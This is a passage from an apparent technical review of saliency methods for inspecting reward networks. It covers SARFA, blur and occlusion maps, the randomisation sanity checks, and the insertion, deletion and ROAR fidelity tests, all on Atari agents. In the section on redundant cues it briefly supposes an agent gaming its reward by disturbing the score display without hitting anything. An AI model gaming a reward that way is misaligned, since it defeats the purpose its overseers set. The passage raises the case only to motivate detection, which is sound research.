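*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced SARFA, the last method in the table. SARFA explains why an agent chose one action over the others, and it can use any kind of perturbation. The paper's motivating example is a chess position in which the white queen has nothing to do with the move the program plays. Removing the queen still lowers the value of every move, so methods based on raw changes in value mark it as important.

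SARFA first turns the values Q of all actions into shares that add up to 1. The share of the chosen action a* is

P(a*) = exp(Q(a*)) / Σₐ exp(Q(a))

Δp is the drop in this share when the researcher perturbs the input. Removing the queen lowers all the values together, so Δp stays small. The method then computes shares among the remaining actions only and measures how much the perturbation changes those, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and a term K:

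K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The score is low if either term is low. (Huber and colleagues' description sets K equal to the divergence itself, which would reverse its meaning, so anyone implementing SARFA should follow the original formula.)

With a single output, the share is exp(R)/exp(R) = 1 for any R, so Δp is zero for every perturbation and the map is blank. D is undefined because there are no remaining actions.

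A preference-trained network does offer a comparison between two clips, and treating the preferred clip as the chosen action makes Δp the drop in the predicted probability of preferring it. But this leaves only one alternative, so its share among the alternatives is always 1, which makes D always 0 and K always 1. The score becomes 2Δp/(1 + Δp), which ranks regions in the same order as Δp. SARFA therefore loses the part that distinguishes it from simpler methods, and it has the same fault as any map of the preference probability, which barely changes where the network is confident. With a network of the form R(s, a, s'), one could compare the rewards for different actions while holding the two observations fixed, but this would only explain how the reward depends on the action.

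This loses little, because SARFA filters out features that affect all actions equally, and any feature that matters in a reward network changes its only output.

### Redundant cues

Covering one region at a time fails when two regions carry the same information. In the toy example with blocks in both places, (1, 1), covering either block leaves R at 0, so both get a score of zero and the map is blank. But the blocks together determine the reward, since covering both gives (0, 0) and raises R to 1.

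Suppose a reward network for a shooting game predicts a point if either the displayed score changes or an enemy disappears. In a frame where both happen, covering the score doesn't change the predicted reward, so the map doesn't show that the network responds to the score. This could hide a serious fault, because an agent that found a way to disturb the score display without hitting anything would still collect the reward.

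The opposite error occurs when the reward depends on two inputs together. If R is x1 × x2 and both inputs are 1, covering either one takes R from 1 to 0. Each input gets a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 although the reward is only 1.

Methods that hide several regions together can detect redundancy. In the toy at (1, 1), if RISE hides each block with probability 0.5, a quarter of its masks hide both. The average output is therefore 0.25, which is also the score of any irrelevant pixel. Masks that keep either block always give R = 0, so both blocks score 0 and stand out as regions that lower the reward. This contrast falls from a quarter to an eighth with three redundant blocks and a sixteenth with four. LIME, with all four combinations weighted equally, gives each block −0.5, the same as integrated gradients with a black baseline. LIME's distance weighting moves these scores closer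 to zero, because the frame with both blocks missing is the furthest from the original.

A researcher can also cover patches in pairs. The 289 positions make 41,616 pairs, which would take over two minutes per frame at the speed of Huber and colleagues' blurring. There are about four million triples, so at some point the researcher has to guess which regions are redundant and cover those.

### Frames the game never produces

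Blurring part of a frame produces an image that the game would not draw, such as an Atari screen with a smeared ball. Greydanus and colleagues made a similar objection to following the gradient, which they said leads away from realistic images. A reward network learns only from frames that the game produces, and training does not directly constrain its output on other images. If the output changes when a researcher blurs a region, the network may have lost information it needed, or it may be responding to the blur itself.

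Covering has the same problem in a cruder form. Greydanus and colleagues point out that a grey square adds colour and edges, which might make a classifier more confident that a picture contains an elephant. Petsiuk and colleagues describe how uncovering an oval region on a plain canvas could make a classifier report a balloon. Blurring avoids hard edges, but Petsiuk and colleagues note that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. A region that the network uses may therefore still score low on a blur map, because the network recovered the missing information.

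A reward far outside the training range is a simple warning sign. If a network learned from rewards of 0 and 1, and a smudged frame produces 6 or −4, the squared score will make that position the brightest spot on the map. R(I') is therefore worth recording for every position alongside the map. This check won't catch every problem, since a network can also return a plausible reward for an implausible frame.

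### Patch size, blur width and fill colour

A perturbation can change the network's output only if it removes something from the image, and what it removes depends on its scale. Blurring with σ = 3 reduces a white 2 × 2 ball on a black background to about 7% of its brightness, while the centre of a white 12 × 12 block keeps about 91%. Because the blur only softens the block's edges, a map made with it will understate the importance of large, evenly coloured objects.

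A patch much smaller than an object leaves most of the object visible, and a much larger one also covers its neighbours. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels on a photograph classifier and, judging by appearance, chose 35 × 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. A square of that size would cover about a sixth of an Atari frame.

The fill colour determines what counts as empty. Huber and colleagues chose black partly because it is close to the background of most Atari games, so a black square mostly removes what it covers, while a grey one adds a new object. But a black square that fits inside a black gap in the Breakout wall changes nothing, so it misses a reward for gaps, as gradient times input does. Blurring does change the gap, because it spreads light into it from the bricks on either side.

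Methods that multiply the image by a mask also fill the masked areas with a colour, sometimes without the researcher noticing. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that when the mask is applied after preprocessing, the fill colour is whatever zero then represents. If preprocessing has centred the pixel values on zero, RISE fills with mid-grey instead of black.

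Huber and colleagues conclude that a perturbation map only measures how sensitive a network is to that type of perturbation. They found this even for blurring, which is meant to avoid having to choose a colour. They advise deciding which perturbations are meaningful for the application before choosing a method. For a reward network, that means asking what changes an agent could make on the screen, such as moving a ball or opening a gap in a wall, which rules out blurring.

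### Choosing between a gradient map and a blur map

Michaud and colleagues choose between the plain gradient and blurring according to the size of the features. They use the plain gradient in their grid worlds, where an observation is 11 × 11 pixels and the goal is a single pixel, because blurring with σ = 3 would spread one pixel over most of the board. In Atari games, the relevant features tend to be blocks of neighbouring pixels, and the reward may not respond to any one pixel alone, so they blur with σ = 3, as in the original method.

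This is sensible advice for a first look, but it is based on which map is easier to interpret, and they don't measure which is more faithful to the network. It also requires knowing the size of the relevant features beforehand. If the network has learned to respond to an unexpected feature, that feature may also be an unexpected size, and checking other sizes by repeating the blur map with σ = 1 and σ = 6 takes a few seconds.

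Making both kinds of map also takes little compute, and their disagreements can be informative. A region that is bright in the blur map and dark in the gradient map may be saturated, like the block in the toy example. Plain black background can show the opposite pattern. Blurring leaves it black, so the blur map is dark there whatever the network has learned. The gradient can still be large, which would mean that lighting a pixel there would change the reward. Anyone worried about what an agent might do to the screen therefore has a reason to make a gradient map, even for an Atari game.

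## Checking that the map depends on what the network learned

Adebayo and colleagues found that some maps from popular saliency methods closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which has no learned weights. Someone who already expects the ball in a Breakout frame to matter could take either image as confirmation. The researchers therefore proposed two randomisation tests, which compare a map of the trained network with a map of a network that has not learned the task.

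### Scrambling the weights and scrambling the labels

To test whether a saliency map depends on the learned weights, the researcher computes the map for an image with the trained network, replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, and computes the map for the same image again. The researcher then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until no learned weights remain. This took 17 steps on Inception v3, a photograph classifier. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the rest as trained, to see which layers a map depends on. If the map hardly changes in any of these runs, it contains little information about what the network learned.

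"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tests whether the maps depend on the training labels. It trains a second copy of the network on the same images with the labels shuffled, so the network can only memorise them. After training, this network gets more than 95% of the training images right but does no better than guessing on new ones. If a method gives this network the same maps as a properly trained one, the maps cannot explain how the images relate to their true labels.

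The weight test needs no training and can run on any finished network. The label test costs a full training run.

### Measuring the similarity of two maps

Both tests need a number for how alike two maps are, and Adebayo and colleagues used three measures.

- Spearman rank correlation orders the pixels of each map by score and compares the two orders. It is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated.
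- The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a small window over both maps and compares the average, the spread and the covariance of the scores inside it.
- The third measure divides each map into cells, records in which directions brightness changes within each cell (a histogram of gradients), and correlates the histograms of the two maps. It responds mainly to outlines.

Spearman correlation also depends on whether the researcher first takes the absolute values of the scores. If new output weights flip the sign of every score in a map, the correlation is −1 with signed scores and 1 with absolute values.

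### Results on image classifiers

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test on every classifier and dataset, because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers lost their learned weights. In the label test, guided backpropagation maps of handwritten digits did change, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a person could easily have accepted them as explanations.

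Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps of a bird photograph, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of the network had been given random weights, and SSIM, the histogram measure and the absolute rank correlation all stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The measures differ because both methods multiply by the input, which keeps the image's structure in the map. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of gradients, the structure of the image dominated the result, especially for images that are mostly zero. Atari frames are mostly black, so a reward network's maps should have the same problem.

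In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the multiplication by the input from integrated gradients. On an Inception classifier, this reduced the SSIM between the original and randomised maps to almost half. On a text classifier, the maps changed after randomisation with or without the multiplication. They recommend making maps both ways to see how much of the map comes from the input, which is easy to do for a reward network.

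A very small network shows where the edges come from. It slides one 3 × 3 filter w over the image x, applies a ReLU to each result and adds everything up:

R = Σ ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

∂R/∂xᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ (summed over k and l from −1 to 1)

Here a is 1 where a unit is on and 0 where it is off. The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on which of the nine units around it are on. In an evenly coloured region all the units are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. The pattern of on and off units changes at an edge, so the gradient changes too, whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. If so, the saliency map of a network with random weights may well outline the ball in Breakout.

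One of their examples is a network that, like a reward network, outputs a single number. They trained it to predict a child's age in months from an X-ray. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of the same network with completely random weights. This is one X-ray judged by eye, but it shows that the failure isn't limited to classifiers.

### Results on Atari agents

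Huber and colleagues applied the weight test to perturbation maps of agents. They trained DQN-type value networks on Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. The agents played Space Invaders and Breakout well and the other two games badly. For 1,000 states of each game, the researchers randomised the five layers from the output downwards and compared the maps at every stage. They also compared each map with a sign-flipped copy and kept the higher similarity, so that a change of sign alone would not count as a change in the map.

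Covering, RISE and SARFA passed, with results comparable to those of the best gradient methods on classifiers. LIME passed on Spearman correlation and SSIM, but its maps were very similar on the histogram measure. Huber and colleagues attribute this to LIME's superpixels. LIME divides a frame into the same patches whichever network it explains, and the borders between patches look like edges in every map. The high similarity is therefore probably due to the choice of measure, not to LIME's maps being independent of the network's parameters.

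The maps from Greydanus and colleagues' blur method changed little when the output layer received random weights. Huber and colleagues found that replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference, but that scoring each position by the value of the chosen action alone, instead of by the changes in all the actions, made the maps depend far more on the output layer. They suggest that the original score, because it combines all actions, reflects a general disturbance in the output layer rather than a change in the decision.

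The formula offers another way to see this. Suppose that blurring one position changes the activity of the last hidden layer by Δh, and that wₐ are the weights from that layer to action a. The score is

S = ½ Σₐ (wₐ · Δh)²

If the output weights are independent random numbers with variance σ² and there are A actions, the average score is ½Aσ²‖Δh‖², which depends on how much the hidden layer changed and not on any learned output weight. Across random draws of the weights, the score's standard deviation is about √(2/A) times that average, or 33% for 18 actions and 141% for one. The more actions the score sums over, the more the map looks like a map of the hidden layer.

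A reward network has one output, so its blur map doesn't sum over actions and should depend more on the output weights than an agent's does. It could still fail the check, because Huber and colleagues' fix also removed the square, and they did not test the two changes separately. A reward map has both changes only if it uses the signed difference instead of its square.

The test result for a single output also varies from one network to another. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) used a smoothed form of guided backpropagation to explain one coordinate at a time of the boxes that networks draw around objects. With random weights, one detector (Faster R-CNN) failed the test for every box coordinate illustrated, and the paper singled out no other detector in this way. The test therefore has to be run on the reward network under inspection, and a pass on another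 network is only a reason for optimism.

### The claim that guided backpropagation works best for agents

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, concluded that the edge-detector finding does not seem to apply to reinforcement learning. They mapped several kinds of agent on Breakout and on Seaquest, a submarine game. They judged guided backpropagation the best method and the most stable, by which they meant that its highlights appeared on most frames of a video. Plain gradients looked noisy to them.

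Their evidence is visual. The maps marked the ball in Breakout, and the fish, divers and oxygen bar in Seaquest. These objects have sharp outlines on fairly plain backgrounds, so an edge detector would probably mark them too. The researchers themselves compare the pattern of positive and negative scores to the Laplace operator, a standard edge filter, though they believe the maps show learned features rather than edges. They report no randomisation test or similarity measure.

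Rosynski and colleagues' account of debugging is better evidence. One agent scored well, but the maps for the part of its network that estimates the value of a state were strong and chaotic, which led them to two programming errors in that part. The maps must therefore have depended on something in the network. But wrongly connected layers are a gross fault, and a map that reveals them may not reveal what a correctly connected network has learned. They also compared an agent early in training with the same agent much later, again by eye. They could have tested their claim directly by randomising the weights of the agents they already had.

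### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a sound method can fail this check because of the task. For example, a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a good map of a trained classifier highlights the digit, and a map of a random network may highlight it too. If it does, the two maps match and the method fails the check.

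They built tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, the classifier had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained a digit and a shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. In a third, each image joined two photographs, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both gave maps that differed from those of a random network and highlighted the relevant object. These results are also example pictures, but the researchers knew in advance what the maps should highlight, which Rosynski and colleagues did not.

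The objection is a good argument against rejecting a method everywhere because it failed on one dataset, but it matters less to someone inspecting a single reward network. If a random network produces the same map, the map is not evidence of what training did, whether the cause is the method or the task. The map could still be correct, since the reward network may respond to the ball even though a random network's map also outlines it. Atari frames contain several objects, so they are more like the tasks that Yona and Greenfeld built than like images of single digits.

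*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) describes two tests that give conflicting results for guided backpropagation. The method does badly on the test that randomises a network's weights. But on three photograph classifiers, it clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured how far the output fell. The paper gives two reasons why the weight test may rank methods wrongly.

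One is that noise scores well. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. For two unrelated noise maps the covariance is about 0. If both variances are 0.04 and C is 0.001, the factor is about 0.012, which counts as an almost perfect result. A method that ignored the network and printed fresh noise every time would pass. Plain gradients of deep networks are noisy, so part of their good score may come from the noise.

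The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to some part of the image, no later layer can, so a faithful map will leave that part dark before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose ten units are each at least ten times as active as ten others, and all twenty connect to the next unit through random weights. By the formula of Binder and colleagues, the probability that the strong group contributes a positive amount and the weak group contributes more is at most about 3%. A faithful map should therefore keep some resemblance to the original, and a method can get a lower similarity score by being less faithful.

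Blur maps of Atari games are dark over plain black background whatever the network has learned, because blurring doesn't change the frame there. If three quarters of the positions are plain background, maps from any two networks automatically agree on all of them. A researcher can avoid this by also computing the similarity over only the positions where blurring changes the frame.

Binder and colleagues agree that a map should change when the network's behaviour changes. They advise using the randomisation test only to decide whether randomisation changes the map, not to rank methods. They suggest that randomising from the input layer upwards may work better, because it removes the strong activations first.

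*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs to the test. One is to reduce the effect of noise by averaging the maps of about 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing the trained and randomised networks. On two photograph classifiers, this made plain gradients and SmoothGrad look clearly worse but barely changed the results for guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one classifier and from 0.50 to 0.46 on the other. Noise therefore explains part of the differences that Adebayo and colleagues found, but apparently not most of them.

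The other repair drops the comparison between maps. It sorts each map's scores into bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins, and measures how much the entropy rises once every layer is random:

(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

Suppose the trained network's map has 95% of its pixels in one bin and 5% in another, and the random network's map has 70% and 30%. The entropies are 0.20 and 0.61, and the score is about 2.1. A positive score is supposed to be good, because a random network should give a less orderly map.

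Comparing the entropy of a saliency map's histogram before and after randomisation is poorly suited to reward networks. The histogram ignores where the pixels are, so if randomisation moved the bright spot from the ball to the paddle without changing its size, the score would be zero. Hedström and colleagues also use the spread of a classifier's output over its classes to judge how much the entropy should rise, and a reward network has no classes. Even on classifiers, none of the ten methods they compared did best on every task. Averaging maps over noisy copies of the input is a more useful fix for the randomisation test, since it works with any number of outputs.

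### The test on a reward network, step by step

For a six-layer network like that of Brown and colleagues, the test could run as follows.

1. Choose frames. Include some where the network predicts a high reward and some where it predicts little. Fix the settings of the saliency method and keep the raw signed scores, without scaling each map separately.
2. Calibrate the similarity measures on pairs of random maps, which ought to score near zero. Huber and colleagues used 100 pairs and got averages between 0.009 and 0.037, with an SSIM window of 7 pixels and histogram cells of 3 × 3 pixels. Adebayo and colleagues used 16 × 16 cells on much larger images, which would leave only 25 cells on an 84 × 84 map.
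3. Make those random maps in the same way as the real ones. For a blur map, fill the 17 × 17 grid with random scores and enlarge it. For LIME, give random scores to the actual superpixels. If the histogram measure is high for these pairs, it is responding to the grid or to the patches and is of no use for that method.
4. Randomise the weights from the output layer downwards, drawing the new ones in the way the network was initialised before training. Repeat from the input layer upwards. Draw several sets of random weights, since one set may be unusual; Kokhlikyan and colleagues used ten per layer. Check that the output still varies between frames, because a network that returns a constant has a blank map, which would look like a change.
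5. Compare the maps with signed and absolute Spearman correlation, SSIM and the histogram measure.
6. Train a second reward network on the same data from a different random start and compare its maps with the first network's. If the maps of two trained networks are as dissimilar as those of a trained and a random one, the method may be too noisy for the test to mean anything, or the two networks may have learned different things. Averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the frame helps to tell these apart.

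Blur maps take about one second each, so 100 frames, six layers and ten sets of weights need 6,000 maps, or an hour and 40 minutes for one direction. Gradient maps are much quicker.

The label test is harder to apply to reward networks. If a network learned from the game's points, the researcher can shuffle the points among the frames and train a new network on them. But most Atari frames earn nothing, so the new network can reach a low average error by always predicting the same small number. The researcher should check that it fits the frames with points before comparing its maps.

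Randomizing preference labels by tossing a coin for each comparison can make them impossible to learn. The labels may put clip A above B, B above C and C above A, and a network that gives each clip one total reward cannot satisfy all three. Two of the eight possible sets of labels for three clips contain such a cycle. When the clips come from ranked recordings, shuffling the ranks of the recordings avoids the problem. With only 12 recordings, a shuffled order can resemble the true one by chance, so the researcher should pick an order that has little correlation with it.

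### What a pass leaves open

A map can pass the weight-randomisation test and still highlight the wrong regions. If the pixels of any gradient map are scrambled in the same order every time, the result still depends entirely on the learned weights, so it passes, but the bright pixels are in the wrong places. Researchers sometimes conclude too much from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, reports low similarity after weight randomisation and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

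The toy reward from earlier, R = 1 − min(1, 2(x1 + x2)), also shows, without an artificial scramble, that a map can pass this test and still miss what determines the reward. With a single block, at (1, 0), the output is saturated and the gradient map is blank, so it misses the block. Changing the weight from 2 to 0.2 removes the saturation and gives both places a gradient of −0.2. The map passes the test because it changed with the weights. Huber and colleagues use the test to find methods that do not work at all, and measure separately, with an insertion test, whether the highlighted pixels affect the output.

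Michaud and colleagues cite the classifier result but do not report randomisation tests on their own reward networks. The classifier result justifies some trust in the plain gradients in their grid worlds. It doesn't cover the blur maps they made for Atari, because Adebayo and colleagues did not test that method. The closest evidence is the weak result that Huber and colleagues found for the method's original formula on agents.

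## Measuring whether the highlighted pixels move the output

The usual way to measure a map's fidelity is to hide or reveal pixels in the order the map ranks them and record how the network's output changes.

### Insertion and deletion step by step

An insertion test on one frame of a reward network runs as follows.

1. Make the saliency map and rank the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
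2. Hide the whole frame by replacing every pixel with a filler, such as black or random noise, and run the network on it.
3. Uncover a small batch of pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and run the network again. Repeat until the whole frame is visible.
4. Plot the output against the share of the frame that is visible, and measure the area under the curve.

Huber and colleagues uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of an Atari frame, so uncovering the whole frame took 84 steps. If the highest-ranked pixels matter most, the output should approach its final value early. Suppose a network returns 0 for the hidden frame and 1 for the full one. With a good map, the output might go 0, 0.9, 1, 1, 1 as each quarter of the frame appears, which gives an area under the curve of 0.85. With a poor map, it might go 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1, which gives an area of about 0.38.

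A deletion test starts from the full frame and hides the highest-ranked pixels first, so a faithful map should make the output fall quickly. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, write the score as

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σₖ (f(x⁰) − f(xᵏ)) (summed over k from 1 to L, then averaged over images)

Here f is the network's output, x⁰ is the original image, xᵏ is the image after k deletion steps, and AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". A researcher can also hide the lowest-ranked pixels first, in which case the output should barely change and a low score is good. Huber and colleagues left deletion out because it closely resembles how perturbation methods make their maps.

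Both tests come from image classification, where hiding the evidence for a class lowers the network's confidence in it. A reward can instead rise when the evidence is hidden. In the toy reward from earlier, R = 1 − min(1, 2(x1 + x2)), a frame with one block has a reward of 0 and an all-black frame has a reward of 1. Suppose we start from the black frame and restore pixels in the order the map ranks them. If the map correctly ranks the block first, the output goes 1, 0, 0, and the area is 0.25. If it wrongly ranks the empty place first, the output goes 1, 1, 0, and the area is 0.75, so the wrong map gets the higher score.

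One remedy is to rescale every curve so that it starts at 0 and ends at 1, which turns the toy's curve the right way up. Huber and colleagues tried this on the value network of their Pac-Man agent, and it gave by far the most erratic scores. Across 28 versions of a covering map, the standard deviation over 1,000 states ranged from 10 to 49, compared with 1.1 to 2.1 when they divided by the output for the full frame. They attribute this to states in which the network gave the hidden frame a higher value than the real one. Another likely cause is that rescaling divides by the difference between the outputs for the hidden and full frames, which is sometimes tiny.

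Dividing by the full frame's output makes no sense for a reward network trained on preferences, because the score would depend on the network's arbitrary zero point. A safer measure is the absolute difference between the network's outputs for the partly covered frame and the full frame. If the saliency map is accurate, uncovering the most highlighted pixels first should shrink this difference quickly, so the area under its curve should be small whether the highlighted object raises or lowers the reward.

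### Insertion scores on Atari agents

Huber and colleagues ran the insertion test on 1,000 states from each of four games. Their agents' networks return a value for every action, which combines how good the state is with how much better that action is than the alternatives. They therefore measured both the chosen action's value, as a measure of the state's value, and that action's advantage over the state's value, as a measure of the choice itself. They hid the frame once with black pixels and once with random noise, and scored random maps as a baseline.

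The table shows the state-value scores for two of the games. Higher is better.

| Map | Frostbite, hidden in black | Frostbite, hidden in noise | Pac-Man, hidden in black | Pac-Man, hidden in noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering with black squares | 5.65 | 0.56 | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Covering with grey squares | 0.50 | 3.54 | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Blurring | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| RISE | 2.40 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
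| Random map | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

On Frostbite, saliency maps made by covering parts of the image with black squares scored about eleven times better than a random map when the test also used black, but worse than a random map when the test used noise. Maps made with grey squares showed the opposite pattern. A map scores high only if it and the test remove information in a similar way, so a high score partly measures how well the two match.

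No method did well on every variant. RISE came closest. It beat random maps on the state's value in all four games with both fillers, though on Frostbite with noise the margin was 0.04 and the standard deviation 1.1. For the advantage, random maps beat every method in the main comparison on Frostbite and Space Invaders when noise hid the frame. The test also favored the methods, because Huber and colleagues had used it to tune the methods' settings.

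The blur method, which Michaud and colleagues used on their Atari reward networks, is hardly distinguishable from a random map in this table, although it did better on Breakout (3.04 to 2.13) and Space Invaders (0.73 to 0.56) with black pixels. The insertion test may account for some of this weakness, because a covering map keeps the sign of each change while a blur map squares it, and the test treats the two differently. For example, a network might return 2 for a hidden frame, gain 2 when the ball appears and lose 3 when an enemy appears, so the full frame gets 1. A signed map uncovers the ball first, so the output goes 2, 4, 1, and the area under the curve is 2.75. A squared map correctly ranks the enemy as the larger influence and uncovers it first, so the output goes 2, −1, 1, and the area is only 0.25.

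This may also explain how an area can reach 5.65. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the curve for an output that jumped straight to its final value would have an area of 1, so the network must have given partly covered Frostbite frames much higher values than the real frame. Holding back the pixels that lower the value would cause this, and so would a network that returns erratic values for pictures it has never seen. The area alone doesn't distinguish these explanations.

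The state-value scores are the closest guide to a reward network, which has no alternative actions to compare. The methods that did best on the advantage matter less here. SARFA, for instance, led on the advantage with black pixels in three of the four games, but it has no version for a single output. Huber and colleagues also found no SARFA map that marked the displayed game score as relevant, while the other methods regularly did, and they note that the game score is a good indicator of the state's value. Checking whether a reward network has learned to read the game score therefore requires a map that explains the output itself, not a choice between actions. The state-value scores are still a rough guide, since the networks tested estimated future reward and learned it by playing.

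### Different tests, different rankings

Tomsett and colleagues examined the tests. They compared four saliency methods and a plain edge detector on 10,000 small photographs, using one classifier that was 86% accurate. They replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

Tomsett and colleagues found that the best-scoring method depended on the colour used to replace the hidden pixels. When they hid the highest-ranked pixels first, gradient times input scored best with the average colour, and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, scored best with random colours. The order of deletion mattered even more. When they hid the lowest-ranked pixels first, the edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input did worst. They suggest that the edge detector did well because it gives low scores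 to large plain areas, and filling a plain area with the average colour removes little information. Most of an Atari frame is plain background, so this version of the test would probably give high scores to almost any map that marks outlines.

They also asked whether a test ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means the rankings are no more alike than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. This result includes the edge detector, which nearly always came last in that test. Without the edge detector it fell to 0.37, and with random colours to 0.13.

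A low α does not prove the test wrong, because different methods may work better on different images. But it does mean that a method's average score is a poor guide to how well it explains a particular frame. Tomsett and colleagues stress that testing one network on one dataset shows only that such scores can be unreliable, and they advise readers to run the same checks on their own networks.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found a related problem when they ran deletion tests on a classifier of breast MRI scans, removing patches in four ways. A lower area meant a better ranking. When they filled patches with an extreme black, far outside the range of the scans, a random ranking scored 0.355 and the six saliency methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358. Removing any patches apparently disrupted the network so much that their order no longer mattered.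 When they blocked the patches inside the network, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the two best methods 0.336.

That way of blocking patches works only in transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, so it can't be used on the convolutional reward networks described here. The comparison with random rankings is worth making for every map, whatever the network. The classifier was only 57% accurate, but Poolpol and colleagues argue that this does not undermine the comparison, because fidelity concerns what the network does, whether or not it is right.

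These checks take little computing time for a single reward network. One insertion curve takes 85 runs of the network. A hundred random rankings of the same frame take 8,500 runs, or about 25 seconds at the speed of Huber and colleagues' blurring. A researcher can therefore compare each map with a hundred random ones and an edge detector, using two or three fillers. In games with a fixed background, one filler can be a picture of the empty playing field, which is closer to what the network saw in training than black or noise. If a map beats the random rankings with only one filler, it is faithful only for that kind of change.

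### Retraining on the damaged images

Hiding pixels may lower a network's performance because the altered picture is strange to it, rather than because information is lost. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour cut a standard photograph classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network could not use it.

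They therefore proposed Remove and Retrain, or ROAR. The researcher makes a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets, replaces the top-ranked pixels in each image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The further accuracy falls, the more informative the removed pixels were. To test this, they generated artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the features with the least informative first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones.

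On photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than the individual maps it averages. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

The method requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified datasets and trained five networks for each setting. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three runs each, 120 training runs in total, and reported results only for small images because of the computation required. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) limited the test to small images for the same reason. It also found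 that smoothing one method's maps raised their score to the level of the best methods, so the benchmark seems to favour smooth maps. This may be because a network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours but not a missing region.

Atari reward networks are small, so the compute needed for retraining is less of an obstacle. The bigger objection is that ROAR tests a different network from the one under inspection. Suppose a reward network for a shooting game responds to a vanishing enemy and ignores the displayed score, and a saliency map correctly highlights the enemy. If the researcher erases the enemies and retrains, the new network can learn to use the score instead, and its predictions barely get worse. ROAR would then wrongly count against the map. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the original one, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant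 feature has been removed. They address this by testing at several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

ROAR can also only score a method over a whole dataset, not a single map, as Tomsett and colleagues point out. This makes it useful for choosing a method before starting work, but not for deciding whether to trust the map of a particular frame. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes the choice of metric as still contentious.

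### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask more generally whether a feature's score can show how the network responds when that feature changes. Their main theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the network is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

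The question is framed as a choice between two hypotheses about what happens near the current input, for example that the output ignores a small change in a pixel or that it responds. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting that the network ignores the pixel, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting that it responds, each for the least favourable network. The theorem states that for any rule that uses only the scores,

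specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

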